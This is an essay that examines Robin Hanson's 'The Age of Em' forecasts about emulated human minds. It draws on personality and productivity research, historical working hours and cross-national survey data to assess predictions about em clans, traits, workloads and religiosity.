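The objection would be stronger if the most able people were less willing to be copied. They might be, since people at the peak of a well-paid career have the most to give up. Anyone who welcomes a million copies of themselves might also have something wrong with them that would show at work. The nearest human comparison Hanson offers is the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. They show that ordinary, functioning people can want far more descendants than their neighbours do, though children aren't copies of their parents and, unlike some ems, aren't expected to end after an afternoon's work. The objection probably doesn't rule out an em economy, but the founders would likely be odd in ways that have little to do with talent.

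Willingness would also matter less if employers didn't need consent. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that humans would at first control which brains they copy, and that without moral or legal barriers they would choose out of pure self-interest. Hanson replies that the first volunteers would be scanned in a world that forbids slavery and would not expect to become slaves. That makes consent more likely at the start, but he admits attitudes could change later.

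### What could keep clans numerous?

Variety of work is the main reason to expect Hanson's thousand clans rather than ten. In his 2012 talk he expected a bigger economy to have more specialisation and more niches, which would give more people something to be best at. But a population of clones might reduce that variety. The online essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines clans sorting themselves over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them, while the variety of products falls by orders of magnitude because a few standard versions are much cheaper to make. Hanson, too, expects competition to reduce product variety. Fewer products would presumably mean fewer distinct jobs.

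Teams also need different minds. Hanson expects members of a good team to vary in their thinking styles, and in 1994 he thought a large family of copies might do badly in trades that depend on creativity. He also thinks it would be awkward to have several copies of one person on the same team. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes firms copying whole teams as many times as they need. A ten-person team therefore needs ten clans, however many times it is copied. The need for variety sets a minimum number of clans for each kind of team but does little to raise the total.

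The time needed for training protects a less able clan only where few workers do the job. Suppose a newcomer is 3 per cent more productive than the clan that currently does some job, but needs ten years of training, during which it produces nothing. Over a fifty-year career, each copy of the trained newcomer produces 1.5 years' more output than a member of the old clan. Ignoring interest, seven copies are enough to make up for the ten lost years. The newcomer would therefore easily take over a job that employs a million ems, but the old clan would keep one that employs three. The number of clans depends partly on how much em work consists of small specialised niches.

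Clans could also leave room for rivals by charging too much. If A licenses its copies for a fee equal to its whole advantage over B, buyers have no reason to prefer A, and B can keep some of the work. Hanson expects some ems to be "open source", meaning that anyone who pays for the hardware may run them. Other clans could then charge only for whatever they do better than the open-source ems, and B would get no work if one of those ems were as good as A.

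Head starts and prejudice would protect established clans. The earliest uploads would have more experience and a proven record, and Hanson thought in 1994 that delaying the technology would increase their advantage, since cheaper and faster computers would let them multiply sooner. He also expects the top clans, who all know one another by a single name such as "John", to discriminate against less common ones. For example, if employers mark down an unfamiliar clan's work by 5 per cent, a newcomer that makes 1.12 units an hour counts as making 1.06, and loses to A's 1.10. Such discrimination could save an established clan that would otherwise fail, but it would also keep new ones out, so it might not increase the number of clans.

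Laws on copying could have a much larger effect. If every country limited each original to a million copies, a trillion ems would have to come from at least a million people. According to RationalWiki's article, humans and early ems would want such rules and have the resources to enforce them. Hanson's doubts about a world government able to inspect everybody's computers apply to these rules too.

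The book briefly considers variations with legal limits on copying, a much larger number of viable clans, and clans that fragment. Wages would stay low in all of these cases if enough good workers still competed for each job, and a larger number of clans could even push wages lower. The social predictions are more fragile, because an em can know a thousand personalities well but not a million. Without legal limits on copying, *Variations* predicts that the number of important clans would shrink during the em era. New tweaks, random changes in each clan's capital, and better information about who is good at what would slowly give the top few clans a larger share of jobs and wealth.

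### A population with very few personalities

In his 2012 talk, Hanson described meeting someone called George. You have never met this George, who is one of trillions, but you know George's history, personality and what he likes. Hanson compared this with life among foragers, where everybody knew everybody.

Having so few originals also affects how much we can learn about ems from statistics about humans. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson keeps reasoning from what humans typically do to what ems would typically do, while insisting that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would supply the ems. Even a random sample might be too small for averages to be reliable. With 1,000 equal clans, chance would move the share of ems with some common trait by only a percentage point or two. But suppose ten clans each have 5 per cent of the population and another 990 share the rest. Chance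 would then matter about as much as it would with 40 equal clans, and could easily move the same share by eight points.

The effect is stronger within one occupation. If 70 per cent of successful clans are religious and a single clan does all the plumbing, there is a 30 per cent chance that no plumber is religious. A forecast that is right about ems in general could therefore be completely wrong about plumbers, judges or soldiers.

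Copies would not stay identical. Hanson claimed in 1994 that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart, and he expected an upload with a million copies to try even harder to be different. Their jobs, friends and ages would differ too. But they would all start with the same temperament, including its faults. If John is an excellent negotiator who loses his nerve when someone shouts at him, every firm that employs Johns has the same problem, and the people who negotiate with them will eventually learn to exploit it.

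## What personality would selection for productivity bring with it?

Employers would copy a worker for his productivity and get the rest of his personality too. Hanson uses this reasoning to predict most of the traits of emulated workers, including intelligence, grit, marriage and early rising. The book's chapter summaries also include mindfulness.

The prediction could come true even if employers don't want any of these traits. Suppose early risers do slightly better work. A firm that copies the best workers without asking when they get up will still employ more early risers than a firm that copies people at random. Hanson predicts that emulated workers will be religious partly because of this kind of selection and partly because they will be poor.

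Most of the evidence concerns the "Big Five", the traits that psychologists measure most often. They are conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), extraversion (being sociable and assertive), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative), neuroticism (being prone to worry and low moods) and openness (being curious about new ideas and experiences).

### How far would selection move a trait?

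If a trait and productivity both follow a normal curve, and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

average shift in the trait = r × average productivity of the people selected

where r is the correlation between the trait and productivity. The other two quantities are in standard deviations from the human average.

An ordinary employer who hires the more productive half of applicants gets people about 0.8 standard deviations above average in productivity. If conscientiousness correlates with productivity at r = 0.2, the new hires are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 standard deviations more conscientious than the average applicant, a difference too small to notice.

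Choosing 1,000 people out of 8 billion is a different matter. Those people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, so

r = 0.2 gives 0.2 × 5.3 ≈ 1.1

r = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 5.3 ≈ 0.5

The average original would be more conscientious than about 86 per cent of humans with the higher correlation, and 70 per cent with the lower one.

These numbers depend on who is available for copying, but not enormously. If each of 1,000 jobs went to the best person on Earth for it, the originals would average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean at their own work, and a correlation of 0.2 would shift the trait by 1.3 standard deviations. If only one person in a thousand agreed to be copied, and willingness were unrelated to ability, employers would choose from 8 million people, and the shift would be 0.8.

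The originals would still differ from one another in conscientiousness almost as much as other people do, because a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96 per cent of the variation unexplained. About one in seven would be less conscientious than the average human, and employers would have copied those people for other qualities.

### Why the shift could be smaller

The formula assumes that the straight-line relationship between personality and performance continues far beyond the range anyone has measured. In-Sue Oh and colleagues used machine learning to look for bends in that line in data on 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company. Conscientiousness was the best predictor of performance, but extremely high levels brought no further benefit, according to the Fox School of Business' summary, *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* (2025). If performance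 rose with conscientiousness in the usual way up to one standard deviation above average and then stopped rising, selection would raise conscientiousness by about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1.1. The data come from a single company, but one would expect a levelling-off if extremely conscientious people spend too long rechecking their work.

The thick tails that Hanson expects in real productivity could also weaken the link. If the most productive workers owe their position to a rare talent unrelated to temperament, then selecting them mostly selects for that talent, and the shift in conscientiousness could be close to zero.

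The right personality also depends on the job. Professional tennis players tend to be more agreeable and conscientious than scientists, while scientists and programmers tend to be more open. The review *Personality and job performance* (2025) emphasises that traits interact with a worker's situation, so the same trait may help in one workplace and not in another, and no one has ever worked in an office staffed by copies.

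Finally, personality traits that correlate with good performance may not cause it. Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick, who carried out the largest synthesis of this research, warned that good performance might change people's personalities, or that something like a privileged upbringing might account for both, according to PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between big five personality* (2022).

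If success makes people calmer, a firm that scans a successful adult gets the calm along with the skill, and Hanson's forecast holds. The forecast would fail if the firm scanned a promising child, who has not succeeded at anything yet. If a privileged upbringing instead explains the correlation between personality and success, the first ems might still have the predicted traits, because employers would be choosing among people who had already done well. But later employers could compare copies doing the same work under the same conditions, and any trait that did not itself contribute to the work would lose its advantage.

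### What studies of workers have found

*Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, that covered 554,778 people. For intelligence, the most useful recent source is *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 between test scores and job performance. Corrections, including one for unreliable measures of performance, raised the correlation to 0.22.

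The table applies the selection formula to these results. The last column gives the share of originals who would be on the expected side of the human average, for example by being less neurotic than most people.

| Trait | Correlation with performance | Shift among 1,000 originals (standard deviations) | Share on the expected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 | +1.2 | 88% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | +1.1 | 86% |
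| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.8 | 79% |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | +0.7 | 77% |
| Openness | 0.13 | +0.7 | 76% |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | +0.5 | 70% |

The figures for openness and agreeableness cover performance of all kinds, including at school, and the rest are for jobs.

Every trait of Hanson's that appears in the table has the sign he expects. If these traits are so useful, why doesn't everybody have them already? Personality is roughly 40 per cent genetic, so one might expect evolution to have removed any type that was simply worse. Dynomight's *Are some personalities just better?* starts from this assumption but, after a review of a few dozen papers, has trouble finding the trade-offs it implies. One explanation is that evolution selects for having surviving children, not for doing well at work. In an em economy the two would be much the same, since the best workers would get the most copies.

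#### Intelligence

Estimates of how well intelligence predicts job performance have fallen sharply. Sackett and colleagues note that Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at 0.51 in 1998, and that a later reanalysis of twentieth-century data reduced it to 0.31. With a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, these correlations imply an average IQ among the originals of about 141 and 125 respectively, and a third, lower estimate implies about 118. Someone with an IQ of 118 is bright, but many ordinary offices have several people who are brighter.

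Some specialists think the retreat has gone too far. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) affirms the evidence for continuing to use such tests in hiring and admissions. Ability may also remain important among ems, even though they would have far more experience than human workers. In data on 10,088 people in 31 military occupations, test scores predicted performance about equally well at different levels of experience, though none of these people had a century of experience, as an em might.

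#### Conscientiousness and grit

Conscientiousness has the most consistent support. Its correlation with job performance is 0.20, and Dang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, found a correlation of 0.199 with academic performance among 45,477 university students, after allowing for the overlap between traits. Athletes are also relevant, since Hanson compares ems with Olympic medallists. *Relationship between Athletes’ Big Five Model of Personality and Athletic Performance*, a meta-analysis of 18 papers, found a correlation of 0.18.

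The measured correlation between conscientiousness and job performance is probably somewhat inflated. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of data on conscientiousness in hiring and concluded that journals had left out too many small effects. They put the overestimate at around 30 per cent, or about 0.06. Zell and Lesick found that independent teams got very similar results, but this is weak evidence against inflation if all the teams used the same incomplete literature.

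Subtracting 0.06 from the correlation for jobs would reduce the shift from 1.1 to about 0.7. If the benefit also levels off at one standard deviation, as in the earlier example, the shift would be about 0.5. Ems would still be more conscientious than humans on average, by about as much as a tidy colleague differs from a typical one. Grit, or persistence towards long-term goals, overlaps so much with conscientiousness that it hardly counts as a separate prediction.

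#### Calm

A correlation of −0.15 makes it fairly likely that ems would be calm. Among athletes the correlation was weaker, at −0.08, and the range of uncertainty included no effect and even a small benefit from worrying.

Hanson has a better argument for calm ems than the correlation. Employers can choose which moment of a person's life to copy, as well as which person. If John slept badly on Tuesday, they can use a copy of him from Monday. Hanson suggests that when an em becomes depressed or lovesick, an employer might go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of treating the em. He also expects employers to want workers whose output varies little from day to day. Even a clan whose original was anxious could therefore send mostly calm copies to work.

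#### Extraversion

Whether extraversion helps depends on the task. Zell and Lesick found that extraversion had a correlation of 0.14 with job performance but −0.01 with academic performance. When Dang and colleagues controlled for the other traits, they found that extraverted students did slightly worse. *Employers' Demand for Personality Traits* (Brenčič and McGee, 2023), a study of job advertisements, found that firms mainly wanted people who were extraverted, conscientious and open to experience.

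An em sales team would probably match Hanson's profile closely. But he also imagines very fast ems who spend a subjective lifetime building one piece of software, alone or in a small team. That work seems much more like studying for an exam than selling insurance, and extraversion might be a handicap in it.

#### Agreeableness and openness

The evidence that selection for productivity would make ems agreeable is weak. Agreeableness has a correlation of only 0.10 with performance, and for athletes the correlation was almost exactly zero. Miriam Gensowski studied the earnings of 856 men and 672 women who had scored in the top 0.5 per cent for IQ as Californian schoolchildren in 1921 and 1922. Gulf News' *How your personality traits affect your paycheck* sums up her results as advice to work hard, not be shy and not panic, even if you are sometimes a bit grumpy.

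However, disagreeable people may earn more because they haggle harder, not because they produce more. Haggling would do an em little good if its clan negotiated wages for everyone. Ems would also have more reason to get on with their teammates. Hanson expects many teams to have members who are created together, retire together, socialise mostly with each other and almost never leave. A brilliant but unbearable engineer can change jobs today, but colleagues in such a team would have to put up with him for their whole careers.

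Hanson leaves openness out of the traits he derives from productivity, although it predicts performance slightly better than agreeableness does and employers advertise for it. By his own rule, he should include it. He may not have wanted to, because a workforce selected for curiosity doesn't fit well with his prediction that ems would care less about variety.

### Married early risers

The link between marriage and productivity is weak evidence about ems, because it may depend a lot on good incomes, which ems would not have. Also, if employers want more workers of one sex than the other, some ems will have nobody of the opposite sex to marry. Hanson suggests that couples could solve this by running at different speeds, or by having one partner send out more spurs. For example, if firms want twice as much work from men as from women, each husband could supply the extra hours through these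 copies, so there would still be one husband for each wife.

He also expects some open-source ems to offer themselves as lovers. This would guarantee everyone an attractive partner of some kind, but it might reduce marriage, because an em in a mediocre relationship would always have an alternative. Hanson's forecast that most ems would form lasting couples may well be right, since people go to great lengths to do so now, but the productivity figures provide little evidence for it.

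The case for early rising is weaker still. *Godless Owls, Devout Larks*, a paper listed in the bibliography *‘Conscientiousness’ tag*, links a preference for mornings with both conscientiousness and religiosity. Early risers may therefore do well at work because they are conscientious, in which case selection would favor early rising only indirectly. If the preference for mornings correlated at 0.3 with conscientiousness and had no effect of its own, raising conscientiousness by 1.1 standard deviations would raise the preference by about 0.3.

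Even the apparent link between early rising and performance may partly reflect supervisors' bias. Yam, Fehr and Barnes (2014), in *Morning Employees Are Perceived as Better Employees*, found that supervisors judged people who started late to be less conscientious and so gave them lower performance ratings, even after controlling for total hours worked and objective performance. Supervisors who preferred evenings were less likely to do this. If human managers use old appraisals to choose the first people to scan, they will favour early risers whether or not early risers do better work.

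Later employers would have little reason to care whether a worker rises early. Early rising is useful now largely because other people keep regular hours, but a kilo-em's day lasts 86 seconds of clock time, so its morning isn't tied to the sun or to when customers are awake. A firm could wake an evening person at whatever hour suited the team, or make spurs from a copy saved at eight in the evening, when she was at her best.

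### The twelve-hour day

Working hours differ from the other traits because they affect productivity directly. An em uses as much hardware in an hour of rest as in an hour of work. Running it more slowly during rest doesn't save anything, because a slower em costs less per minute but needs more minutes to get the same rest. So if two ems work equally well and one works an extra hour a day, that em produces more for the same cost. Firms would select for willingness to work long hours even if it correlated with nothing else.

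Hanson's twelve-hour day comes to 84 hours a week with no day off, or 72 with one. This would be less of a change than it sounds. *Seeking what work cuts stories*, on Overcoming Bias, gives figures from the American Time Use Survey for 2010. On an average weekday, Americans aged 15 and over spent 1.2 hours eating and drinking, 0.7 on grooming, 1.7 on household activities, 0.7 on shopping and similar errands, and 0.35 travelling for work. An em in virtual reality could skip nearly all of that and free about four and a half hours. Somebody who now works eight hours a day could then work twelve without losing any sleep or leisure. In practice the change would free less time, because the survey also covers retired people and others with more time for chores, and because many people find cooking dinner a rest from work.

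Hanson compared weekdays with weekends for clues about what people give up when they work eighty hours a week or more. People slept only about 10 per cent less on weekdays, but they spent half as much time socialising and 70 per cent less time on religious and spiritual activities. The drop in religious activity is partly because most churches hold their main service on a Sunday. Even so, the comparison suggests that a workaholic em might struggle to be as sociable and devout as Hanson expects.

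### Have people ever worked this much?

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* cites average work weeks of 68 to 75 hours for men in the United States, France and Germany from around 1820 to 1850. A 72-hour week for ems would be in the middle of that range. Our World in Data's *Working more than ever* gives similar figures for 1870, when workers in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, or 60 to 70 hours a week for 50 weeks.

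So ordinary people, not only a driven few, have kept up something close to Hanson's schedule. It is less clear that poverty alone made them do it. The economic historian Robert Whaples describes a dispute over whether Americans had always worked from first light to dark, or whether hours rose in the early nineteenth century. By one calculation, hours per farm worker increased by 11 to 18 per cent between 1800 and 1850. English labourers before then were not rich, but they probably averaged closer to six hours of heavy work a day. Long hours seem to have depended on how employers organised work as well as on what people needed to earn.

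People who report very long hours today are a less reliable guide. A 2011 US Bureau of Labor Statistics study compared people's estimates of their usual working week with their time diaries. Those who claimed 75 hours typically worked about 50, according to Slashdot's *People Who Claim To Work 75-Hour Weeks*. Anyone who studies today's workaholics to learn about ems may therefore be studying people who work a fairly normal week and are very unhappy about it.

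### Does output keep rising?

Long hours only help an employer if the worker gets more done. In *Work Hour Skepticism*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questioned a popular claim that five eight-hour days maximise long-term output in every industry studied. His follow-up, *Construction Peaks At 60Hr/Wk*, cites a 2001 review that put peak total output at 60 hours a week. A 2005 paper on 88 long construction projects found the same peak, so the extra output lasted beyond the first few weeks. Hanson thought the peak could be higher for hardy people and for less physical work.

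Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* (2026), a page by a company's operations research team, compares two studies. In British munitions plants during the First World War, output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week. Beyond that, a 1 per cent increase in hours raised output by about 0.17 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero. Researchers found no such threshold at a modern call centre.

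If the munitions figure applied to ems, going from 49 to 72 hours a week would add 47 per cent to an em's hours and about 7 per cent to its output. A human employer who pays by the hour would be foolish to ask for this. An em's employer is already paying for the hardware, so the extra output is almost free. It is also larger than the lead of about 3 per cent that Hanson expects the best clan in a job to have over the second best. Competition would push hours up until total output stopped rising, long after output per hour had started to fall.

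This also explains why studies that favour shorter hours do not necessarily count against Hanson. Shangguan, DeVaro and Owan (2021), in *Enhancing Team Productivity through Shorter Working Hours*, examined construction design projects at one Japanese firm, using a model in which productivity rises with hours and then falls. But they define productivity as output per hour, which peaks at shorter hours than total output does. Their work is a stronger reason for caution about his suggestion that desk workers can work longer hours than builders, since design is desk work.

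Working longer is useful only until total output peaks. If em work resembled construction, that peak would come at 60 hours a week, and an em who worked twelve hours every day, or 84 hours a week, would produce less than one who stopped at about eight and a half hours a day.

Spurs could avoid much of this, because exhaustion that builds up over weeks only affects an em that lives for weeks. A rested em could make a thousand spurs in the morning, have them work twelve hours, and continue the next day from a copy that had done very little. The factory studies would then be mostly irrelevant, and employers would care about how well an em keeps performing within a single day. The surviving em might remember an easy life, like the plumber who recalls working two hours a day.

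### Would they be workaholics by temperament?

A spur on a twelve-hour shift may spend its whole existence working. It has to get on with the job even though there will be no evening off, but it doesn't have to work compulsively. Selecting for conscientiousness would not produce compulsive workers anyway. *Work addiction and personality*, a meta-analysis, found only negligible correlations between work addiction and the Big Five traits, the largest being about 0.10. Conscientious people were, if anything, slightly less addicted. Making the population one standard deviation more conscientious would change its average work addiction by a tenth of a standard deviation at most.

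In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that most of the people we most respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics. His example is Scott Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist. But such people often gain a lot from another hour's work. Life & Letters (2014) includes an argument that very long hours in America have increased most among very high earners because their pay rose so sharply. Ems on equal, near-subsistence wages would have no such incentive, and a lawyer who works every weekend to make partner might go home at five if there were no partnership to gain.

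The same writer thinks long hours spread from high earners to their employees, colleagues and even spouses. That would support Hanson's forecast, because a few keen clans could lead their teammates to work longer too. Firms would also offer copies of many people the same low pay and quickly find out who works hard without the bonus. The forecast that ems would be very focused on work is therefore better supported than most of the profile, even though today's workaholics are poor evidence for it.

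### The effect of age

Most ems would be subjectively 50 or older, and Hanson thinks age would also make them more trusting, composed, agreeable, conscientious and open, and less neurotic. He expects older ems to have stronger attachments, differ less by sex, lie less and commit fewer crimes.

Age would push conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism in the same direction as selection, but simply adding the two effects could count age twice. If older workers are both calmer and better at their jobs, part of the correlation between calm and performance is already an effect of age.

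The reasons people change with age also matter. Some of the change probably comes from experience, since people who have been through many crises at work find the next one less alarming. An em would get this experience too, and more of it. But some may come from the ageing body, such as falling testosterone in men, and an emulation of a 25-year-old need not include that. Its makers could presumably keep the modelled hormones at their level on the day of the scan. An em with a subjective age of 90 might then still have some of a young man's appetite for risk.

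Openness is the doubtful trait on the list, because Hanson expects old minds to become inflexible and eventually lose their jobs to younger ones. An old em might stay curious while finding it harder to learn, but if she could no longer adapt to a new way of working, her colleagues would not see her as very open.

Some ems would be young. Hanson expects firms to give trainees varied experiences, hoping that a few turn out exceptionally well, and he thinks young ems would defy rules and authority more than young people do now. Firms would then copy the trainees who became the best workers. A typical em might be a steady, trusting 60-year-old who vividly remembers being a difficult teenager.

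## Would low wages bring back religion and other farmer values?

Hanson expects ems to be religious partly because of selection for productivity and partly because he thinks poverty changes what people value. A surgeon who gave little thought to God, honour or obedience might therefore have copies who care about all three. This idea comes from a theory about the last ten thousand years that Hanson developed on his blog in 2010, six years before the book.

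### From foragers to farmers and partway back

In *Two Types of People*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes foragers and farmers, who sound like modern liberals and conservatives respectively. Foragers work fewer hours, travel more, talk openly about sex, share what they have, and make decisions by long discussions in which everyone has a voice. Farmers are polite and self-controlled, work longer at duller jobs, have a strong sense of honour and shame, accept their rulers, and believe in powerful gods who punish wrongdoing.

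He explains the resemblance in five steps:

1. Humans foraged for about two million years, so it comes naturally to us to share food and resist anyone who gives orders.
2. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, rewarded less natural behaviour, such as tedious work, planning ahead, defending property and obeying superiors.
3. Genes had too little time to adapt fully, so culture had to push people into farming ways. Farmers feared the gods, and they feared that their neighbours would shun them.
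4. Industry made people rich, which weakened the pressure, and values drifted back towards the forager pattern.
5. Ems would be poor, so the pressure would return.

Work is an exception to the fourth step. Rich people accept more orders and ranking in school and at the office than most farmers would have, because they would otherwise lose their incomes.

In *My Political Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admits that the theory has a "gaping hole" because it doesn't explain why the pressure to hold farmer values should weaken when people get rich. A rich farmer could have used his money to follow those values more closely, by raising his children more strictly and building a bigger temple.

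Hanson explains farmer values mainly by fear. In *Fear Made Farmers*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Past*, he argues that threats work best on people who are barely getting by. A poor farmer might starve if the village shunned him, but a rich one could hire help or move away. In 2017 Hanson restated the theory in terms of safety. Foragers talked problems through and tolerated eccentrics when their band felt safe, but wanted toughness, conformity and proof of loyalty when famine or enemies threatened. Which version is right hardly matters for humans, because rich people are usually safer, but it matters a lot for ems, who would be poor and fairly safe.

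The history of religion doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. According to Overcoming Bias' *Why Did Religion Change*, early farmers made sacrifices to capricious gods, and nobody much cared what individuals believed. A new kind of religion appeared only about 4,000 years ago, near the "Axial Age", when historians often say the great moral religions began. If so, people farmed for some 6,000 years without much help from gods who cared about morals, and fear of the neighbours would have had to play a larger part in enforcing farmer values.

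Razib Khan, who writes about genetics and history, called Hanson's method "thin" in *Farmers, foragers, and us* because it draws a long series of inferences from coarse generalities about human history. He contrasted it with work that starts with detailed data on particular societies.

### The dreamtime

In *This is the Dream Time*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls our era the most deluded and least adaptive ever. He calls behaviour adaptive if it leaves more descendants in the long run or helps a culture spread, whether or not it makes people happy or good.

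One of his explanations is that wealth protects us from our mistakes. A subsistence farmer who is wrong about when to plant may lose his children, but an office worker who is wrong about diet usually just wastes some money. Another explanation is that humans evolved to show off more in good times. Food rots, but friends and reputation last until the next famine, so it made sense to invest in them when food was plentiful. We now live in a very long period of plenty, and Hanson thinks this is partly why we overspend on medicine, education and politics.

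Hanson expects the dreamtime to end when people are poor again and competition punishes mistakes. Ems don't farm, but he sees a reason farmers' values could still return. In the Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future*, he argues that neither the forager nor the farmer style would suit the distant future as it stands, but that farming at least shows how a culture can quickly get people to do unnatural things. Ems would have to do some very unnatural things, and their cultures could reuse farmers' tools, such as religion, honour and politeness.

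In Hanson's account, ems could end up religious in two separate ways. Poverty might make individual ems more fearful and therefore more devout. Or devout groups might outcompete the others, even if poverty made no individual em more devout.

### What would return, and what would not

According to the book's chapter summaries, ems would put more value on honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less on sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety. Their culture would emphasise the long term and include more rituals, perhaps with more group singing. Traditional religions could continue but would need new doctrine about copies, such as whether an em has anything to confess if a spur it made steals something and then ends.

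Hanson makes an exception for sex, expecting attitudes to stay closer to those of foragers. Ems reproduce by copying, so they have little need for the rules that helped farmers ensure their land went to their own children. In 2010 he had suggested that ems could keep farmers' self-control without their monogamy or love of land.

The exception is sensible, but it means that poverty would bring back a farmer value only if that value is also useful to ems. Hard work and long-term planning clearly would be useful, and hierarchy probably would be too, since large firms need managers. Honour is more doubtful, because farmers valued bravery in war and often had to rely on reputation, whereas Hanson expects ems to have efficient courts and recordings of almost everything they do.

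### Why religion might be useful to ems

The 2016 blog post *Rituali e religione* quotes the book's summary of the research. Religious people today tend to be happier, healthier and more productive. They smoke less, exercise more, earn more, commit less crime, and are more likely to get and stay married. Belief also tends to strengthen with age, and most ems would be old.

Some of these advantages would disappear in an em. If a devout plumber does better work because he is rarely hungover and because he is honest and persistent, a firm that copied him would still benefit from his honesty and persistence, but not from his sobriety, since ems wouldn't get hangovers.

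A randomised trial gives some support to the idea that religion can make people more productive. In *Randomizing Religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) studied a programme of Protestant teaching for very poor households in the Philippines. Six months after it ended, participating households were more religious and had higher incomes than the control group, possibly because they had become grittier. They did not work significantly more in total. But two years later they were no longer more religious than the control group, so an em's employer might have to keep paying for religious teaching.

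If religiosity had a correlation of 0.05 with productivity, selecting the 1,000 most productive people would by itself raise average religiosity by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, a much smaller change than a religious revival.

Hanson also thinks religion might help ems accept hard terms, including deletion when a more efficient version becomes available. He imagines the motto "Onward Christian robots". A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted this, arguing that religious people accept death less readily than their reputation suggests and might worry about damnation. In any case, employers who wanted calm ems could copy calm people, religious or not.

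Hanson's last reason is that religion bonds groups. He cites the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who studied why strict churches are strong. Anyone can claim to be loyal, but a half-hearted member won't give up alcohol and every Saturday for the group, so arbitrary rules show who is committed. Ems might not need this test, because Hanson expects team members to read the surface of one another's minds, which seems a less demanding way to find out who is loyal.

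Cognition and Culture's *'Big Gods' book club* contrasts this account of religion with another, in which belief is a side effect of how human minds work. We readily imagine minds without bodies, and we tend to think that things happen for a purpose. Ems would inherit both habits from their originals, and an em who remembers having a different body would easily believe that a mind can leave its body. Some ems would therefore probably be religious at any wage, but this second account gives no reason to expect more religion when wages fall.

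Religion also takes time, and every hour of an em's time costs money. One hour of worship a week uses 0.6 per cent of an em's hardware budget, or nothing extra if it replaces other rest. Two hours a day would use 8 per cent, which is more than the roughly 3 per cent lead that the best clan in a trade might have over the next best. Competition would favour religions that are quick to practise, or that ems can combine with rest or work, for example by singing while they work, as farmers did.

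### What the surveys of nations show

Hanson bases his claim about poverty mostly on surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions about God, authority, family, work and tolerance. Two factors, each a single score summarising answers that tend to go together, capture about 70 per cent of the variation between nations. One factor tracks wealth. Poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism and trust in authority, while rich nations put more on individualism, tolerance, pleasure, nature and leisure.

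Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had just cited studies of nations, not of individuals, and had explained what he meant by "conservatism". Caplan answered that most people use the word differently, so Hanson was bound to confuse them.

They could both be right about the numbers. Suppose 30 per cent of people at every income level in a rich country are devout, and 80 per cent at every income level in a poor one. Income then doesn't predict who is devout within either country, although national wealth is a strong predictor across the two. If the world worked like this, a banker in the rich country who lost all his money would be no more likely to start praying. Poor countries would be devout because of something people there share, such as schools, customs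 or what their parents taught them. Ems would all be poor together, but they would bring customs and childhood memories from wherever their originals grew up.

Caplan accepts part of the pattern. He agrees with Hanson that rich people and rich societies are more socially liberal, but says they are also more economically conservative. This second claim counts against Hanson's prediction that poor ems would care less about sharing. If getting richer makes people less keen on redistribution, getting poorer should make them keener.

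National wealth also predicts the whole bundle of values better than it predicts religion. The United States is richer than most of Europe and more religious, while China and several formerly communist countries are quite secular at much lower incomes. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, political scientists whose surveys Hanson cites, usually map the world's values on different axes from his. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Religion belongs mainly to the first, and a country can move along one axis without moving much along the other.

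The closest thing to Hanson's scenario might be an educated society that suddenly becomes poorer. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that several formerly communist countries moved towards survival and traditional values during the economic collapse of the 1990s. This fits Hanson's theory, but these countries' governments had also stopped discouraging religion, which could by itself explain a religious revival.

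### Does insecurity make people religious?

Danger seems to make people more religious. Henrich, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *War Increases Religiosity*, surveyed 1,709 people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan after civil wars. People more affected by the fighting were more likely to take part in religious groups and rituals, even years later. The violence struck people more or less at random, so this is much better evidence of causation than a comparison of rich and poor nations. Jeanet Bentzen (2019), in *Acts of God?*, found that people around the world become more religious after an earthquake hits their district.

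Studies of how money affects religion have more mixed results. Daniel Chen (2010) found in *Club Goods and Group Identity* that families whom the Indonesian financial crisis of the late 1990s hurt more did more Koran study and sent more children to Islamic schools. The effect was weaker where people could get credit, which suggests that families were partly using religion as insurance, since members of a religious community help one another through hard times. By contrast, Thomas Buser (2015) reports in *The Effect of Income on Religiousness* that when a change in the rules for a cash benefit in Ecuador gave some poor families more money than others, the families who got more went to church more often. He suggests that taking part in religion costs money.

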